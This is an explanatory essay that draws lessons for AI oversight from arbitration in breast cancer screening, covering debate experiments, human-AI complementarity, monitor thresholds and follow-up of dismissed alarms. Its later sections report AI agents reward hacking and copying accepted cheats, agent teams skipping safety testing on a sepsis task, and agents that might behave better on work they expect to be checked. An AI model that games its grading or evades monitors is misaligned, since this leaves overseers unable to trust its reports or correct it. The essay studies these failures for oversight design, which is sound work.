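When the AI worked well, the supporting reader design required a second person to read the X-rays of 60% of patients, while the independent reader design required none. But the supporting reader design sent 39% of patients to arbitration instead of 60%, so it was cheaper if an arbitration cost at least three times as much as a reading. The breast screening study by Kelly and colleagues put that ratio at five.

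Chen and colleagues also tried a model that scored every point as 0. It did little harm in either design, but this result does not apply to screening. About 81% of the points were 0, and the researchers measured averages, which a few missed abnormalities hardly change. In screening, an AI that passed every woman would be right 99% of the time but would miss all the cancers the programme is meant to find.

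Under triage negatives, such an AI would agree with the first reader about every woman that reader passed, so the second reader would never see these women. In the English data from Quinn and colleagues, 17 cancers per 10,000 women were flagged by only one reader. If the second readers had flagged half of these, eight or nine cancers per 10,000 women would go unflagged, while the workload and recall figures would look excellent.

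Whether an AI flags too many women or too few therefore matters as much as the design of the workflow. Staff soon notice when it flags too many, because readings and arbitrations increase, as they did in the London services. When it flags too few, the workload falls and the harm may take years to show. Using the AI as a safety net or an additional reader protects against this second kind of failure, because two people still read every examination, provided that they do not come to rely on the AI.

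### The EDITH trial

Britain's EDITH trial is comparing two of these designs with ordinary double reading. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial randomly assigns each centre one approved AI tool to use throughout, and randomly selects which arrangement the centre uses on each clinic day. The trial includes five tools, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*.

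In one AI arm, the AI replaces the second reader. In the other, it triages examinations much as it does in MASAI, and the readers know its result. Disagreements go to arbitration in both arms. In the triage arm, so does every examination with a very high AI score, even if the readers pass it. The first readers therefore cannot dismiss such a score by themselves, as they could under MASAI's basic rule.

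EDITH aims to detect at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. MASAI exceeded that detection target, but the London study found only about 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 when AI replaced the second reader. EDITH's second-reader arm will probably miss the target unless its arbitrators uphold more of the AI's flags than those in London did. The trial will record arbitration rates and readers' behaviour, which should help explain any difference between the arms.

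The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that EDITH is now recruiting. Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In the trial's registry entry, the first women were due to join in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. The listed participants include the Derby and Burton trust, whose radiologists had judged the AI they tested unsafe for clinical use.

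The first analysis will cover detection and recalls but not interval cancers. Measuring those requires three years of follow-up, so the final results are unlikely before the end of 2031.

### The designs side by side

The last column of the table considers an AI that has failed silently and passes every examination as normal.

| Design | Who can raise an alarm | Who can dismiss it | Work and results | If the AI passes everything |
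|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader (London and the five UK services) | The human reader or the AI | Arbitrators | Reading time down by about a third, arbitrations up by 60%; hardly any extra cancers after arbitration | One person reads each examination |
| AI as third reader (Stockholm) | Either radiologist or the AI | Consensus discussion | 1,886 extra cases to discuss; 19 extra cancers | Double reading continues |
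| Safety net (PRAIM) | Either radiologist, or the AI through an alert | The radiologist who sees the alert, then the consensus conference | 2,233 alerts; 541 recalls; up to 204 extra cancers | Double reading continues, perhaps less carefully because of the "normal" tags |
| Additional read (GEMINI) | The readers, or the AI after they have finished | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 reviews; 55 recalls; 11 extra cancers | Double reading continues |
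| Triage with marks shown (MASAI) | Only the human readers | The human readers | 44% fewer readings; 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 | One person reads each examination |
| AI clears low-risk cases (*Nature Medicine* study) | Readers, but only on cases the AI has not cleared | The AI, for cases nobody reads; people, for the rest | Two-thirds of examinations unread; 15% more cancers and nearly 15% more recalls | Nobody reads any examination |
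| AI counts only when it and the first reader both pass a case (GEMINI simulation) | The first reader, or the second if the case reaches them | The arbitrator | 37% fewer readings; 12% fewer recalls; no extra cancers | A second person reads only what the first has flagged |

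## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees stronger AI

An arbitrator in breast screening usually has at least as much training as the readers whose disagreement they settle, but in scalable oversight the judge may be less capable than the AI systems. Researchers study this situation with questions whose answers they already know, so they can score the judge. The judge is either a person without specialist knowledge or a weak AI model standing in for one.

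### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, a judge could pick the correct answer without being able to work it out alone. Consultancy is a simpler arrangement in which one AI advises the judge and nobody argues the other side.

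The 2018 proposal left open whether people would understand such debates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments. In early tests on reading comprehension, debate often did no better than simple baselines. Work in 2024 had more success with more persuasive debaters, but most of the positive results come from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate could do worse than having the judge answer the question directly.

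Screening resembles the second situation, because the arbitrator sees the same images as the AI. According to a 2025 study cited by Jiang and colleagues, AI debaters argue more persuasively for answers they believe, which helps the judge only when those beliefs are correct.

### Letting the AIs resolve their own disagreement

Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative called disagreement resolution, which borrows from mediation between people. Two AI consultants first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, reasoning step or smaller question that causes the disagreement. Each consultant then reconsiders its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. The judge takes no part in it, but reads the whole transcript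 afterwards and gives a final answer.

The researchers compared this with a debate in which the consultants had to defend their first answers for five rounds. In a third arrangement, double consultancy, the judge read arguments from two consultants who never responded to each other.

The questions came from three sets of very difficult multiple-choice problems: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which the two consultants disagreed and one of them was right. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the share of correct final answers, averaged over the judges and question sets.

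| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and in eight of them the difference was statistically significant. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. It also did worse than double consultancy, so the consultants' attacks on each other's arguments seem to have confused these judges more than they helped.

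But a judge who ignored the discussions and always accepted the first answer from Claude or Kimi would have been right slightly more often than with any of the three methods. In practice, a judge may not know which consultant is better, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller sample in which each consultant's first answer was right about half the time. The 12 published results average 59% for disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. Always trusting one consultant would have given about 50%, so the discussions in disagreement resolution helped on average. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude mostly talked each other into the wrong answer, and accuracy was only 34% to 36%.

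The judge made very little difference to these results. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The accuracy of disagreement resolution therefore mostly measures how often two stronger AIs settle on the truth by themselves. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", and nearly all of the method's errors must have been of this kind. A judge who sees two experts agree has little reason to object, just as an arbitrator in screening never sees a cancer that both readers have passed. The experiment also left out every question that both consultants got wrong from the start, so it does not show how often such a judge would be misled overall.

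The consultants' confidence would not have given much warning of their errors either. The paper scores it by the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting "high" as 75%, so lower scores are better. Scores were around 0.1 when a consultant kept or adopted the right answer and around 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. A consultant that always reported high confidence would have had similar scores, 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the consultants seem to have been confident most of the time, whether or not they were right. Jiang and colleagues instead take the scores to mean that the consultants were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth.

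The outcome also depended on which consultant changed its answer. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86% of its moves, so it added little to its partner's opinion. More than 40% of those switches were to a wrong answer. Claude switched in 46% of its moves.

In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution outperformed debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from opposing arguments that a weaker one cannot follow.

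The experiment relies on the consultants to reason honestly and follow their instructions. A dishonest AI could presumably mislead the judge by exploiting a discussion meant to reach agreement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable to dishonest models. They also did not train any AI with either method, and such training could change how the consultants behave. Every judge was an AI model, so it is unknown whether people would question an agreed answer more often.

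### Dividing cases between people and AI

Experiments with human judges have focused on complementarity, where people and AI do better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested for this on a common oversight task, checking whether an AI's statements are true. They used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini that careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate.

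The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. If confidence was above 62%, the AI's answer stood. Otherwise, several people decided by majority vote. They were recruited online for general competence rather than skill in fact-checking.

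The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting the people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold for handing sentences to people because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

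This resembles the screening designs in which the AI decides the clear cases and people read the uncertain ones. It works only if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong and people are better than the AI on the cases they receive.

### When the AI's reasoning misled people

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. Nine groups saw the AI's output, each presented in a different way, and one group had no help.

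People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People still over-relied on the AI when its confidence score was added, and also when they saw only the verdict and the score.

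Only the version that showed people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their overall accuracy. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct, and did not fall when it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

One group saw a short form of debate, consisting of an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided over-reliance, but participants did no better than without help, even when the AI's own verdict was correct. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the arguments.

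When a larger group used the evidence-only version, the combined accuracy of AI and people reached 91.3%. Practice probably explains some of that improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore make more skilled raters less accurate.

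### A wider test on safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same benefits across 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, and others whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. The 416 raters worked separately, and the human answer to each question was the most common answer among three of them.

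Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. Only the people were right on 12.7% of all questions and only Claude was right on 15.5%, so Claude was right in 55% of the cases where just one side was. Someone who could always tell which side to believe would have been right on 78.0% of the questions.

People were also more useful partners for an AI than a second AI was, because their mistakes overlapped less with the AI's. On the questions set aside for testing, a judge who always picked the right answer when either partner gave it would have been right 78% to 79% of the time with people and one of the models, compared with 75% with Claude and Gemini.

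The practical methods achieved almost none of this potential improvement. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's, mostly based on confidence, in 260 combinations of datasets and methods. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. On some questions, every answer sampled from the AI was wrong. In the dangerous household tasks, this caused one rule to discard 39 correct human answers in favour of Claude's. The fact-checking study succeeded with a similar rule, but it covered only one task and an AI that was usually less certain when it was wrong.

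Two kinds of AI help made people's mistakes more like the AI's. In one, Claude offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Claude's suggested answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5%, then 61.7% | 62.5%, then 64.5% |
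| Their accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

With AI help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Still, individual cases show how it could mislead people. In one, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called the denial deceptive. Three others saw suggestions from Claude that included this judgment, but two of them chose the wrong one.

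Listing the correct answer among the options was not enough for raters to choose it. On the deception questions, when Claude's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Dividing a question into smaller ones often left people mostly reviewing the AI's work. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller questions.

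### Teams of AI agents that check less

Adding more AIs does not necessarily add more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Each agent or team had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

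The single agent wrote all the software. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models.

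Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem.

On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, partly because the AI that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had ended. In a second task, building a news recommendation system, teams also promoted more misinformation than single agents, but differences in checking explained less of the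 gap.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

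Two people reading the same mammogram are similarly tempted to rely on each other, but the comparison is loose because both are responsible for the whole examination, while each coder was responsible for only one part of the software.

### How often the judges themselves disagree

Most of these experiments could score a judge because the questions had known answers. In many real oversight tasks, the only available standard is expert opinion, and experts often disagree. In HealthBench, a collection of AI responses to health questions, physicians decide whether each response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most responses had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

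Physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, and the physicians agreed only modestly more often than this. When a language model, GPT-4.1, graded the same responses, its grades matched the physicians' about as often as the physicians' grades matched each other. It would be hard to show that a judge trained or tested on these labels does better than that.

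The disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Less direct evidence is that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to the individual case, but that figure overstates the disagreement because it also includes real differences in quality between responses.

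Missing information mattered more, with the odds that physicians disagreed about two and a half times as high when the health question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no such uncertainty. The odds were no higher than usual when the medical evidence was unclear. Physicians can apparently agree that a good response should admit uncertainty, but they fill in missing details differently. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

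AI judges do not avoid this problem. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, compared how often radiologists and three AI models disagreed about findings on chest X-rays. The overall rates were almost identical, at 31.8% between radiologists, 32.3% between an AI and a human, and 33.8% between two AIs. But the rates for individual findings were very different:

| Finding | Two humans | An AI and a human | Two AIs |
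|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Nothing abnormal | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

The rates between humans, in the first column, come from a different set of X-rays than the other two columns, which share one set, so comparisons with the first column are only approximate. The AIs disagreed with each other about whether an X-ray was normal in about a quarter of cases, but they disagreed with humans in nearly half. Anyone who took the AIs' agreement as a sign that they were right would have missed this difference. The comparison does not show whether the AIs or the humans were right, because it measured only agreement and had no independent test of what was wrong with the patients.

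## What screening implies for the design of scalable oversight

Research on breast screening and research on AI oversight have been largely separate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses reading head CT scans as an example, and Jain and colleagues cite work on medical AI that defers to clinicians as related to their own method. Nobody seems to have drawn lessons for AI oversight from arbitration in breast screening. The five design points here are therefore inferences from the screening results, and some apply to other AI systems better than others.

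### The person who decides can cancel out a better AI

In London, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration, but its lead was only 9 afterwards. Something similar could happen when an AI monitor flags bad behaviour by other AI systems and a person decides which flags to act on. If a better monitor raises more correct flags but the person finds the additional ones unconvincing, the monitor will score higher in tests but stop little additional bad behaviour.

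Jain and colleagues cite oversight research on CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in AI-written code. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A developer should therefore test a monitor and its reviewers together after every upgrade, on cases with known answers.

The arbitrators may not have been the real limit in London, though. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The judge also made almost no difference in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, and their mathematical model shows why. The judge can be right in two ways:

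- The two AI consultants agree on the right answer, and the judge accepts it.
- The consultants still disagree, and the judge picks the right side. A judge who knows nothing does this half the time.

If the consultants agree in 96% of cases, replacing an ignorant judge with a perfect one raises accuracy by only two percentage points.

But an overseer who nearly always accepts an answer the AIs agree on, as in the model, offers no protection when that answer is false or harmful.

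### Further tests settle a disagreement better than a vote

Having readers vote on the same image adds opinions but no new information. The Stockholm trial gives a rough idea of what a majority vote would do. If the hospital had recalled the women flagged by at least two of the three readers, it would have recalled 1,745 women instead of 1,353 and missed 28 of the 235 cancers. The additional recalls might have revealed other cancers, so the net effect is uncertain. But the vote would have missed all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, and finding such cancers is the main reason to add an AI. The trial could count those 19 only because the clinic tested the women.

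People who oversee AI can often test its work themselves by running disputed code, opening the source that an answer cites or repeating an agent's actions on an isolated computer. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people benefited from seeing the evidence without the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest that such help may matter more as AI surpasses its overseers' abilities, because they may need evidence, tests or smaller checkable tasks to assess answers they could not have produced.

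Investigating a disagreement takes more work than voting on it, and one hospital in the English prostate study gave up compulsory adjudication after 11 cases. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, treats the burden of oversight as something to measure and report alongside an agent's reliability. Overseers can reduce this work by starting with the quickest check. In Aberdeen, most reviews took less than 30 seconds.

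Some disagreements can't be settled by a test, such as those over a cancer's grade or the tone of an answer to a patient. A vote may then be the best method available. Whoever uses the votes to train or score an AI should record how they split, because a two-to-one decision is much weaker evidence than a biopsy.

### The alarm threshold is an oversight decision

Only 7% of the cases that the London arbitrators reviewed involved cancer. Overseers looking for rare but serious misbehaviour by AI would also review mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 records of AI agents at work, 10 of which contain sabotage. At a low threshold, it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other records, so reviewers receive 109 alarms, of which about one in 12 is real. At a higher threshold, it catches 6 and wrongly flags 0.2%, so reviewers receive 26 alarms, of which nearly one in four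 is real.

A busy team would probably prefer the higher threshold, but it lets three more acts of sabotage through unreviewed. These misses involve no reviewer error and leave no dismissed alarm to re-examine, so the choice of threshold needs at least as much scrutiny as the reviewers' decisions.

The research team in London agreed in advance on rules for balancing sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. Warren and colleagues expect that in live use, a screening centre's staff would agree to the operating point. An AI company could similarly require the people responsible for safety to approve a monitor's threshold after seeing how many known problems the monitor would miss at that setting.

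A more accurate AI would ease this trade-off. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which traditional detection software placed 1.59 false marks per examination, compared with 0.12 for Google's AI. Even at 0.12, most of the cases arbitrators reviewed were false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists alert fatigue, in which false alarms lead people to stop paying attention to warnings, as one way oversight can fail.

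A company could also have a second AI filter the alarms before people see them. This would save the reviewers time, but the second AI would have its own threshold and might dismiss the same real problems that the reviewers would have struggled to recognise.

### Someone has to follow up dismissed alarms

Reviewers at Derby and Burton dismissed nearly all of the AI's additional flags, with no test to show whether they were right. If an AI company's staff dismissed nearly every alarm from a monitor, the company would likewise be unable to tell whether the monitor was useless or the staff were missing real problems.

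AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has taken a step towards measuring such misses. It uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations of other models, and it tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified. It still treats the cheating rates it gets from the monitor as lower bounds. This kind of test shows how often a monitor misses cheating that people can recognise. Finding other kinds requires investigating cases that looked harmless.

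The number of checks can be manageable. If about 4% of dismissed alarms were real, as in London, following up a random sample of 370 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. In Stockholm, that would have meant giving a more sensitive test to about a fifth of the women whose AI-only flags the arbitrators dismissed.

Finding rarer problems takes a much larger sample, as it does for missed diagnoses in pathology. An organisation is more likely to find them if it checks more of the high-scoring alarms, as long as it records each case's chance of being chosen and weights the results accordingly. It can also add known examples of misbehaviour to the queue without telling reviewers which they are.

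Following up an alarm should often be easier in AI oversight than in medicine, because it may only require reading a log or rerunning a task, not calling a healthy woman back for a scan. The results of these follow-ups can also help reviewers learn when to trust the monitor.

### Errors shared by the AI and its overseer raise no alarm

In the English data, neither human reader flagged 73 of the 170 cancers per 10,000 women, so arbitration could not have found them. Similarly, an overseer who makes the same mistakes as the AI cannot catch them, however accurate both are on average.

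Overseers are more useful when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in errors as a correlation, where 0 means two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. The correlation was 0.41 between people and an AI and 0.60 between Claude and Gemini, so people were the more useful check.

An overseer can also differ from the AI simply because they know less, which limits how much they can add. Shi and colleagues show that there is a limit even for a perfect method of choosing between a person's answers and an AI's. Its gain over the more accurate of the two cannot exceed the share of cases where only the person is right or the share where only the AI is right, whichever is smaller. In their data, the maximum gain was 12.7 percentage points. As AI improves, the share of cases where only the person is right may shrink towards zero.

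The human contribution to oversight is still worth protecting while it exists, and AI assistance can erode it. In the same study, people without help correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for robots, compared with 81.2% with one form of AI help and 84.9% with the other. One remedy is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI's, as the Aberdeen readers did. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce over-reliance.

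Independent judgement does not help when a problem is hard for everyone to see, so an organisation also needs to test some of the cases on which the AI and its overseer agree, as is done in pathology.

### When an overseer should defer to the AI

One reasonable reading of this evidence is that people should defer to AI more often where its record is better than theirs. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The London arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags on interval and next-round cancers about as often as they dismissed its false alarms.

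On the other reading, the human veto is worth keeping because it removes false alarms. The same arbitrators kept the recall rate from more than doubling and still recalled over 90% of the cancers found at the original screen. A veto can also limit the damage when an AI stops working properly. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but these recommendations are not evidence of how well that approval works.

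A human veto is worthwhile only if people separate real alarms from false ones better than a stricter threshold would, because a stricter threshold also removes false alarms and needs no human work. The London arbitrators could clearly tell real alarms from false ones only for cancers found at the original screen.

A short calculation shows when deference makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a disputed alarm is real, *M* the harm of missing a real problem and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost if

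*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

*M* divided by *F* must be greater than the number of false alarms for each real one. The table gives that number for four kinds of disagreement. The first two rows show the number that results from accepting the AI's alarms, and the last two show the number that resulted when programmes did not accept its negative results.

| Disagreement | Women with cancer | Women without known cancer | Unnecessary recalls per cancer |
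|---|---|---|---|
| London: the AI flagged, arbitrators overruled it | 93 | 2,307 | 25 |
| PRAIM: safety-net alert after a radiologist had passed the examination | At least 204 | At most 2,029 | At most 10 |
| Stockholm: the AI passed, arbitrators recalled | 18 | 605 | 34 |
| PRAIM: the AI tagged as normal, arbitrators recalled | 20 | 1,885 | 94 |

A programme that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall should act on every PRAIM alert, keep overruling the AI in cases like London's, and stop recalling women in the last two rows. If it considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad, it should accept the London flags and keep the Stockholm recalls, but the recalls in the last row would still do more harm than good.

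These ratios are rough. The London figure is favourable to the AI because it assumes that tests at the time would have found all 93 cancers. If they had found only half, there would have been about 50 unnecessary recalls per cancer. Some women in the PRAIM alert group would have gone to the clinic anyway because of the other radiologist. Even so, the large differences between the rows suggest that a programme should have different rules for different kinds of disagreement. The case for deferring to the AI is strongest when it is very confident, in either direction. Warren and colleagues mention one such rule, which would recall women with very high AI scores without arbitration.

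Less likely alarms are worth investigating when a missed problem could be catastrophic. If missing an act of sabotage were 1,000 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an alarm would be worth investigating even if it had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. By the same reasoning, an overseer who suspects sabotage should accept an AI's assurance that nothing is wrong only if such assurances are mistaken less than about once in 1,000 times. Showing this with 95% confidence would require investigating about 3,000 disputed cases and finding no mistaken assurances.

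High overall accuracy cannot replace that record, because deference changes the outcome only when the AI and the overseer disagree. The record therefore has to come from disputed cases, and someone must have investigated those cases regardless of whose judgement was followed. It also has to cover the current version of the AI and the kind of case in question. Among 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines in London, the AI arm found two fewer than the human arm. The difference could be due to chance, but Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the AI's training images while making up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

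### Where the comparison with screening breaks down

A screening AI does one narrow task, but an AI agent may write thousands of lines of code or carry out a long series of actions, and a reviewer may not know what kind of mistake to look for. The possible harm also varies much more, so a single value for *M* may hide the few cases that matter most.

The AIs in the screening studies also read each woman's images in the same way, whatever the arbitrators had decided about earlier women. AI agents, by contrast, can respond to what reviewers accept. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. After seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when the label showed that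 an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

The effect also spread to a different problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A reviewer who accepts one cheat may therefore cause many others, whereas a screening arbitrator's mistake harms one woman. Rejecting a cheat may not be enough if other agents can still see how it worked, so an organisation may also need to remove it from their shared records.

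How often agents cheat varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

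If an AI agent games its grading, its track record is a weaker reason to defer to it. A mammography AI cannot behave better on the cases that researchers plan to follow up, but such an agent might if it can tell which work someone will check. Its record would then look better than its behaviour elsewhere. Checks therefore need to be hard for the agent to predict or recognise.

Some of an agent's work also has no test that can settle whether it was right, as a biopsy can. If an AI recommends a research strategy and the project fails, a better strategy might have failed too. A subtle flaw in software may go unnoticed for years, or until it causes serious harm. Overseers can still record how the AI performs on similar tasks with known answers, but they have to assume that it behaves the same way on the tasks they cannot check.

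The points about rare problems and shared errors transfer best to general AI agents, because they rest mainly on arithmetic. Testing disagreements and checking a sample of dismissed alarms are still good ideas for these agents, but both depend on finding a test that the AI cannot game.

### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics sometimes has such a test. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, without anyone having to judge it line by line.

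The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that one independently written checker checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

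This procedure avoids several problems with arbitration. The result does not depend on whether a reviewer finds the argument convincing or whether its author is honest. Separately written checkers are less likely to all share an error, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory. The community also ran the checks on an exported file that could not execute code, so malicious instructions in the original could not have interfered.

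People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example in which a short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the code doesn't exclude it. The statement is therefore false, because the equation holds when all three numbers are zero. No proof of it could pass the checker, but a proof of a slightly wrong statement that happened to be true could.

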